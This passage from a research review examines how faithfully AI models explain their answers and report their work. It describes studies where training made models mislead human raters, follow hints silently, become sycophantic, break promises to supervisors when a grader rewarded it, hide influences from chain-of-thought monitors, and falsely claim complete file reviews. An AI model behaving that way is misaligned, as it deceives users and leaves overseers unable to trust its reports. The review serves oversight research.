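Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) ran a very similar experiment in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave a small language model math problems and a page of worked solutions that often included the one it needed, and told it not to use the solutions. A reward model then picked the best of 16 responses, each with a chain of thought and an answer. Selection raised the share of correct answers from 75.2% to 93.6%. The share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

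To test whether the model used the forbidden solution, the researchers replaced it with the solution to an unrelated problem. Accuracy fell by 18.8 points without selection and by 15.0 points with it. The selected responses therefore still depended on the forbidden solution, though apparently no more than unselected ones, and selection must have improved accuracy about as much when the solution was missing as when it was present. Selection made the responses more accurate but less candid. The reward model favoured correct answers and penalised open breaches of the instruction, but it could not detect silent ones.

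On another task, selection also made the underlying behaviour worse. The model had to choose a pronoun for someone with a stated profession without relying on gender stereotypes. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. Misleading explanations became less common when Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model evidence of what the language model would have answered without the forbidden information. This supports the first premise, since the problem shrank when the rater could see more.

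There is also some evidence that appeal and accuracy trade off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the factors that made AI more persuasive about politics tended to make its claims less accurate. The most effective prompt, which told models to persuade with information, substantially reduced accuracy. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were rated accurate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. It also found that guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that accounted for alignment could together improve both persuasion and alignment, so the trade-off is not fixed. Political persuasion may also differ from explaining an answer.

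### The best-known experiment

Ferreira and colleagues used a reward model instead of human raters, so their results do not show whether people would be misled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

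For reading, the researchers used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of task. The other was more general and imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied mainly on simple tests.

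In all three cases, human approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
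| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard when judging the trained models' outputs. On the reading task they used the full three minutes in both conditions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs. Wen and colleagues attribute the change to the outputs themselves. The original reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, whereas the trained model's were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

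The researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than before. On the reading task, these models' arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This comparison suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading outputs, and that training a model to be correct is not enough to make its explanations useful to readers.

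### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They reran the training for the reading task with the general reward model and at first got the same pattern, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But they noticed that each trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Even the published model from before this training had answered B 88.5% of the time. They then examined the code.

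During training, the code cut off each story to fit a 482-token limit. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that they did not for 86% to 88% of the questions. It answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was probably a reasonable, though imperfect, judge of this.

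The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. A table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the inputs to the model in training, which was given part of it, so readers could hardly have learned from the table that the reward model lacked the story.

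Training mostly could not select for accuracy, because the model being trained usually could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not have identified it. Training still made the arguments more appealing.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take in a whole story, gave the full story to both models, and had the model in training write its argument before its answer. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% to about 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%.

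They also tested the repaired set-up with the old restrictions on the story restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was clearly a large part of why the original models learned so little. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. Changing the model, or having it argue first, must have made some difference, but they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

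The original team disputed that these were bugs. It replied that a reward model without the story stands in for real people, who don't have time to check a long article, and that judges in earlier research on debate had not seen the whole story either. It also said that developers with less computing power than the leading laboratories commonly cut long texts. It maintained that the models had learned to mislead without anyone intending it, but conceded that intention is a matter of degree.

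This defends the reward model better than it defends the shortened stories. Overseers often have to judge claims they cannot check, although the evaluators in the experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it. But a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold the story from the model. The main worry about selecting for approval is that a model may have information its raters lack and give them the answer they want to hear. In most of the reading examples, the model was given too little of the story to work out the answer either.

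In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human studies or retrain with the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same problems there. They ran only smaller checks on programming. They found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They doubt that this explains most of the effect.

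They also did not measure how convincing the repaired model's wrong answers were. It still got about 28% of the questions wrong, and evaluators might have accepted more or fewer of those answers than before. The rise in accuracy does not show which, because in the selection model accuracy and the appeal of wrong explanations can rise together. For an overseer, the most important finding of the original experiment was that evaluators accepted wrong answers, and nobody has tested whether this still happens after the repairs.

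The critics agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in real products whose developers optimised for users' feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators usually give the ratings. Their doubt seems justified. The reading experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce persuasive nonsense when neither the model nor the rater has access to the truth, but weak evidence about what happens when the model does have access.

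### Do raters reward agreement?

Newer research tests the argument on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, because this behaviour is narrower and easier to measure. Users may find a sycophantic explanation of their own error very satisfying.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when selection increases sycophancy. Suppose a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Give each possible response a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that earn the same reward or less. They prove that selection changes the rate of agreement by N times the covariance between agreement and the rank raised to the power N − 1. With 16 responses, a rank of 0.5 becomes 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.00003, so the change depends almost entirely on responses near the top. Selection increases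 agreement if agreeing responses are overrepresented among those top responses.

Choosing the highest-reward response from several can make a model's answers more or less sycophantic, depending on which responses the reward model scores highly. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses agree with a user's mistake, but 40% of those in the top tenth by reward do. The highest-reward response of 16 comes from the top tenth about 81% of the time. If agreement is spread evenly within the top tenth and within the rest, the chosen response agrees with the mistake about 36% of the time. If only 5% of the top tenth agree, it does so about 8% of the time.

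Shapira and colleagues then measured those preferences. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or an objection to a correct answer, and had a model write 64 responses that gave in to the user and 64 that stood by the facts. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, reward models gave a higher average score to the responses that gave in. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement with the user more common on these prompts, as the theory predicted, and less common on the rest. A developer who looked only at the average across all prompts could miss the large minority where selection favoured giving in.

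One possible reason for the bias is that raters share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, as when users rate a chatbot's replies.

Human preferences look less biased toward agreement than the argument might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets of human choices. The preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These differences were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

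But there were exceptions to these averages. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena data, the source of Wen and colleagues' general reward. In a dataset designed to sample diverse values, it was −2.3, meaning raters slightly preferred the less agreeable responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating procedure and the choice of raters both matter.

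They also found pressure to agree that did not come from human raters. When a small model was trained against an automated judge, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher if the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness than if they played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without any further training.

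Some sycophancy is present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the other five, the score fell or stayed the same, so the average change across all nine was only about a quarter of a point. Most of the models' sycophancy was already present after pre-training and training on examples of how to answer users.

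Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a partial explanation for the conflicting results. The 13 models they studied deferred to claims in the prompt, such as a professor's statement that the answer is B, after pre-training alone. The tendency to give up a correct answer because the user objected mostly arose later. But it had already increased when models were trained to imitate example responses, before any preference training, so preference training cannot be the whole cause. Yao and colleagues also warn that a model may change its answer less often after training simply because it was more confident to begin with, even though the user's claim influences it just as much.

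Both studies used small models, of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and commercial developers may use much stronger preference training. Approval may also affect the earlier stages, if whoever writes or chooses the example responses prefers agreeable ones. Still, the evidence supports only the claim that approval amplifies agreement on particular kinds of question, not that it causes most sycophancy.

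### Models that side with their grader

Rather than just learning to agree, a model could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

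The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users or developers preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies followed the grader, their behaviour would differ in a predictable direction. The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party correctly.

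They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Later versions tended to do more of what the grader rewarded. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

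This is evidence about graders in general more than about human approval. The grader in the documents was automated, the tasks mostly involved code, and o3 had not yet received the safety training given to released models. The trend also varied from test to test. But if a model treats human raters of its explanations the same way, its honesty with them will depend on whether it expects them to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could do well on alignment tests for the same reason.

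The 9% figure can be read more hopefully, because the late version usually kept its promise when it thought the grader valued honesty. A developer who could reliably recognise and reward honest explanations might get them, but recognising them is difficult.

### Two reporters with the same ratings

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this difficulty with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the future that looks best. In some of these futures, a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The system has to represent the tampering somehow to predict what the camera will show, so the information exists inside the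 system.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that can use the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on simple situations where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. At least two kinds of reporter could do well in training. A direct translator converts what the system has worked out into human terms. A human simulator answers with what it calculates a person would believe after watching the video.

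The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every situation that people understand correctly, so they earn the same reward. But when a thief tampers with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Developers therefore can't tell which one they have trained from the approval it earns in the simple situations.

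Human mistakes make the problem worse by favoring the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get 10 wrong. The direct translator loses reward for answering those 10 correctly, while the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they think the problem is serious even with perfect labels.

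The bank could face the same problem if it trained a reporter to explain its scoring model and rewarded explanations that loan officers judged correct. The reporter might learn to describe the model's use of the postcode, or it might learn to describe what a loan officer would expect the model to use. The officers could rate both kinds of explanation equally highly on applications where the postcode made no difference, but where it did, they might well prefer the explanation that matched their expectations.

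Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator, and they look for methods that would work even in the worst case. The direct translator might be easier to learn, since the system has already worked out what is happening. But it also has to convert the system's concepts into human ones, and if the two sets of concepts are very different, imitating a person could be simpler.

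One proposed remedy favours reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the actions and what the camera shows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state to generate random numbers that pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary with the state without conveying the system's knowledge.

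The experiment with the forbidden solutions is closer to this thought experiment than the other experiments on approval described here. The language model had information that affected its answers, and the reward model could not detect whether the language model had used it. Selection favoured responses that did not mention the solution. But the language model mentioned the solution in only 2.7% of its responses before any selection, so approval can have caused very few of the omissions.

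## How accurately AI systems explain their own answers

The experiment with the forbidden solutions tested only one small model, which may have avoided mentioning the solutions because it was told not to use them. In general, the accuracy of a self-explanation depends partly on its kind, because models write different kinds at different times and developers train them for different purposes.

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model. If an applicant asks why the model rejected her application, it explains a decision it has already made. Users are the main readers of such replies, and developers train models largely to give replies that people approve of. The model may also have written a chain of thought before it decided, which developers and automated monitors read. Training for this kind of reasoning usually rewards the final answer, so the chain of thought has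 to help the model get the answer right but does not have to persuade anyone.

The bank might also use the model as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file reader. The agent finishes with a report, for example that it checked all 200 loan files for missing documents. The manager who set the task may read the report instead of the files, and another agent may rely on it to continue the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that developers often give an agent a single reward for a whole run, so the same reward covers both the work and the report.

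Anyone with a log of an agent's actions can check its report of them. But no log records the reasons behind an answer, so researchers have to find those reasons by experiment.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment, published in 2023, in which Turpin and others arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

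In 2025 Chen and others tested newer models trained to reason at length. They used a form of the counterfactual test, asking each question once by itself and once with a hint such as "the answer is C". When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

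With rates like these, a monitor can conclude little from a chain of thought that does not mention a hint. Suppose that a hint changes a model's answer to 40 of 100 questions, and that the model mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases and in none of the other 60. The hint then changed the answer in 30 of the 90 cases without a mention. The absence of a mention therefore lowers the chance that the hint changed the answer only from 40% to 33%.

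The rates also depend heavily on the hints. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, rather than 39%. DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, mentioned them 7% of the time, so training models to reason may have made them much more likely to mention hints.

Hint experiments can also overstate the problem, because some answers change by chance and a chain of thought that omits a hint may still include other steps that mattered. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that newer models follow such hints less often, so the test has fewer cases to measure. This does not mean that newer models are more likely to mention the hints they do follow.

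A chain of thought can also misstate a calculation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gave the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct length of 13 in a later step without comment. The steps as written don't lead to its final answer, so the network must have done some of the calculation without writing it down.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

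This explanation would teach a child addition well, but it misdescribes how the model adds. There is no reason to suspect that the model is concealing its method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own methods for doing arithmetic without writing out the steps.

The tracing method captures only part of a model's computation, even for short prompts, so it cannot rule out that the model also carried the 1. But in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark also found an unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. These models represented numbers as points on a spiral, and the researchers propose that the models added two numbers by manipulating those spirals.

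People make similar mistakes about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own choices, so they give reasons that seem plausible, much as an onlooker would.

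The resemblance to the models that favoured option B is striking, although the causes may differ. It also suggests testing whether a model explains its answers any better than an onlooker could.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar question. The researchers gave 18 models short descriptions of people or situations and asked a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a similar record that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age, and had a second model predict what the first would answer. The second model made one prediction after seeing only the original answer and another after also seeing the explanation. The researchers did this for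 7,000 pairs of records, using five models as predictors.

Explanations made the predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Predictions that are already good have less room to improve, so the researchers also divided each gain by the largest gain possible. For example, a rise in accuracy from 75% to 82% is 7 of a possible 25 points, or 28%. On this scale the models scored between 11% and 36.5%.

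To test whether a model's own explanation helps more than another model's, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the same scale. Part of this advantage may come from models' access to their own chains of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write chains of thought, also had it.

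This is good evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. In the GPT-5 family, where a model's own explanations had the largest advantage, the scores were 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what a sensible reason for the answer would be.

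*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports less encouraging results for models' descriptions of how they generally behave. The descriptions stayed stable when models were asked repeatedly, but each fitted other models about as well as the model that gave it. A model might still be able to explain a particular answer with some accuracy, even if it can't accurately describe its general habits.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did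 much the same.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are least accurate about the influences people would object to. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. The researchers think most failures occurred because complicated reasoning is difficult to put into words. However, explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas, where they provided 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for diabetes.

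Models sometimes answer the same question differently, which also limits the score. Someone who always predicted the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, would have scored only 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall. The score is also an average over ordinary decisions, so, like the counterfactual test, it reveals little about models that have an incentive to misreport their reasons.

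### When the reasoning has to be on the page

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before writing each word. If a task needs more steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Emmons and others argued in 2025 that this makes some misconduct hard to hide, because the model cannot carry it out without writing down some of its reasoning. Their experiments covered only Google's Gemini models.

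In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the main experiment in October 2026 with eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly. In one version of each question, a hint in the surrounding text openly gave a wrong answer. In another, the model had to do a calculation to find out which wrong answer the hint indicated. The researchers measured how often models chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and compared this with how often they chose the same answer when there was no hint.

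All eleven models followed simple hints without acknowledging them more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always acknowledged them. The largest excess with harder hints was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, although that model received a different kind of hard hint.

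This considerably strengthens the original finding, but the experiment can't show why it became rare for models to follow a hint without disclosing it. A model might be unable to use a hard hint without spelling out what it is doing, or it might be less inclined to use the hint once it has spelled that out. Only the inability would protect an overseer from a model trying to hide something.

Dhoot and colleagues found signs that models write about hints partly because they are willing to, not only because they need to write to work them out. They tried five kinds of hard hint at three levels of difficulty, and measured how much written reasoning improved each model's accuracy in working them out. Claude Opus 4.8 could do large multiplications almost as well without writing, while most of the other models could not. Even when models could have worked out a hint without writing, they usually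 wrote about it. This openness is good news about these models, but they could lose it through later training.

The stage of training may affect how openly a model admits to following hints. The researchers ran the simple hints on four published stages of one model, OLMo 3. After learning to imitate example responses, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about them. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and described switching to the hinted answer. After further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of those it did follow. It tended to construct a justification for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. Because the test covered only one model family, the result merits follow-up but doesn't establish an effect of preference training.

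#### Influences that need no calculation

Many influences on a decision require no calculation. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (August 2026) tested some of these on seven models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. For example, they asked a model to choose between two flights, then asked again with a passing remark that people had criticised one airline for its labour practices. In a matching version, they told the model to act on the criticism and hide that it had done so. Whenever the added detail changed the model's decision, they checked whether a monitor could detect its influence in the chain of thought.

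They also tried adding an instruction of the kind a developer might use to prevent bias, such as to focus on price, timing and convenience. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence in three of the four tasks:

| Task | Told to act on the detail and hide it | Passing remark | Passing remark, with an instruction to stay on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
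| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Choosing software for a program | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The fourth task used a pattern like the one in the 2023 experiment, with the correct answers to the example questions always in the same position. For six of the models, the monitor detected the pattern's influence in only 5% of the answers the pattern had changed. The exception was Grok 3 Mini, at 75%.

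Models ordered to hide something were usually easier to catch than models that weren't, because they tended to write about the orders. Many tests of monitoring rely on such orders, so they may overstate how well monitors would notice ordinary bias. The researchers also told this monitor exactly which detail to look for, an advantage a real monitor would lack. On the other hand, it saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of that detail.

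The most troubling result came from the developer's instruction, which barely reduced how often the remark changed the decision in the everyday choices but cut detection from 16% to 5%. A developer who then read the chains of thought would find mostly sensible discussion of price and convenience, and might conclude that the instruction had removed the bias.

To test whether reasoning reveals more when a model needs it to reach an answer, Duzan and Cooper Stickland split the facts in some of the remarks about everyday choices into chains. Instead of reading that an airline's parent company had withheld wages, the model had to work out who operated the airline, who handled its baggage and which firm had received a fine. The monitor then detected 51% of the influences, up from 12%, which supports the idea. It may have missed the rest because a model may need to write down the links to identify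 the implicated airline, but does not need to write that this settled its choice. Most models had to reason in writing once a chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not have to until it reached fifteen, so more capable models may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

An overseer would therefore have a better chance of catching an agent that had to plan a complicated theft than of catching a loan model that marked down applicants from certain postcodes.

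### What agents report about their work

AI agents often report their completed work inaccurately, even though this should be easier than explaining their reasons, because their own records contain the facts. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real users' coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

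The inaccurate claims often accompanied real work. One developer wanted an agent to update a proposed change to a shared program. The agent combined the code, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the proposal had not changed. The developer noticed only because the proposal still showed conflicts.

The same study analysed 339 other claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Others misreported a number, credited work to the wrong version of a program, or presented a guess about the cause of a fault as fact. Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody challenges, since users are more likely to notice that something doesn't work than that a technical explanation is wrong.

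Smyth and colleagues measured one kind of false report more precisely. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems, and to say how they had carried out the review. The task was feasible, since all the files would fit into each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. They had also planted defects in the files:

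| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

When agents skipped files, their reports were misleading 80% of the time. The agents that admitted gaps had missed the most defects, but their users would know that someone still had to check the skipped files. Users who rated the reports by how reassuring they were would probably prefer the misleading ones.

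Every model was misleading in at least half of its incomplete reviews, but in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim about the review in only 10% of cases, but in 66% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 always said whether its review was complete, admitting the gap in 41% of cases and falsely claiming a complete review in 59%.

The rates from the review tasks do not apply to ordinary work. There were only five tasks, and the researchers made them demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the 37% figure came from ordinary use, and there have been other incidents outside experiments. In September, *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

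Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. Graders may have rewarded reports that looked successful without checking the work, so that admitting failure would have lowered the model's reward. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then have included no cases where a model falsely claimed to have finished a task, and such claims would appear only on longer tasks. Neither explanation assumes that a model intended to deceive anyone.

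### Training models to report accurately

If training caused some of these inaccuracies, different training might reduce them. To correct false claims by its o3 model, OpenAI gave it impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues still found that 94% of the later GPT-5.6 models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The figure might have been even higher without that training, but it evidently did not teach the models to admit when they had left unfinished tasks they could have completed.

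Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded accurate explanations directly. In July 2026 they described the following procedure:

1. Record a model's answer to a question.
2. Insert a word, or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and record the new answer. If the answer changes, the insertion was influential.
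3. Have the model write 16 explanations of the new answer.
4. Reward each explanation that mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that was not influential. Give nothing to the rest.
5. Adjust the model to make the rewarded explanations more likely, and repeat.

Half of the insertions in the training data influenced the model's answer, so a model could not do well by mentioning all of them or none. The researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, which started near 0. For inserted words, training raised it to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. If each model omits influential insertions as often as it mentions ones that had no influence, Llama's explanations are right about the insertion 77% of the time and Qwen's 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

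The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, with correlations above 0.5 for inserted words, but still did not mention the influence when they explained their answers. So a model that omits an influence may have information about it but no training to mention it unprompted.

For inserted opinions, the paper reports the same correlations, 0.66 and 0.61, after both the reward-based training and the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a mistake. The researchers labeled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels as the model changed, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the model's decisions instead of its explanations. Training on inserted words also transferred poorly to opinions. Llama models scored only 0.18, and Qwen models showed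 no transfer.

#### Confessions

In OpenAI's work on "confessions", which Joglekar and others published in December 2025, a model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. The method does not require the model's ordinary explanations to be accurate.

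Suppose an agent earns a point when its code passes tests, and it passes by cheating. If one grader judges the answer and the report together, the agent may lose its point for admitting the cheating, and training would then discourage admissions. If the two are rewarded separately, the agent keeps the point for passing and earns another for confessing. This removes the penalty for honesty but does not by itself discourage cheating. Developers would have to use the confessions to find and fix the problem without teaching the model to expect a penalty for confessing.

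The method had low false-negative rates, meaning that models seldom misbehaved without confessing. *Split Personality Training* also describes a related study in which Li and others trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple answers and found that the models then became more likely to admit hidden objectives. The paper's own method trains honest reporting into a small add-on to the network, which is switched off while the model does its main work, so the honesty training cannot change how the model does that work.

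Models also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. Llama confessed to each trait in answer to 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so at most once. Some of the confessions may have been true, since a model can invent citations without any special training. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had no planted flaw but still gave a specific and alarming confession about maximising engagement and data.

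False confessions matter because most systems may be aligned. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 systems are misaligned, and that 90 of those confess. If 20% of the 900 aligned systems also confess, there are 180 false confessions, and only one in three of all confessions is true. If 2.5% of the aligned systems confess, there are about 22 false confessions, and four in five of all confessions are true.

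#### When nobody knows the truth

All of these methods need a grader that can tell an accurate report from an inaccurate one. When the report comes from an agent, the grader can check it against the agent's records. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that does this for each claim in a report. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Developers could use such a detector in training, but they would then reward the 13% of unfaithful claims it misses.

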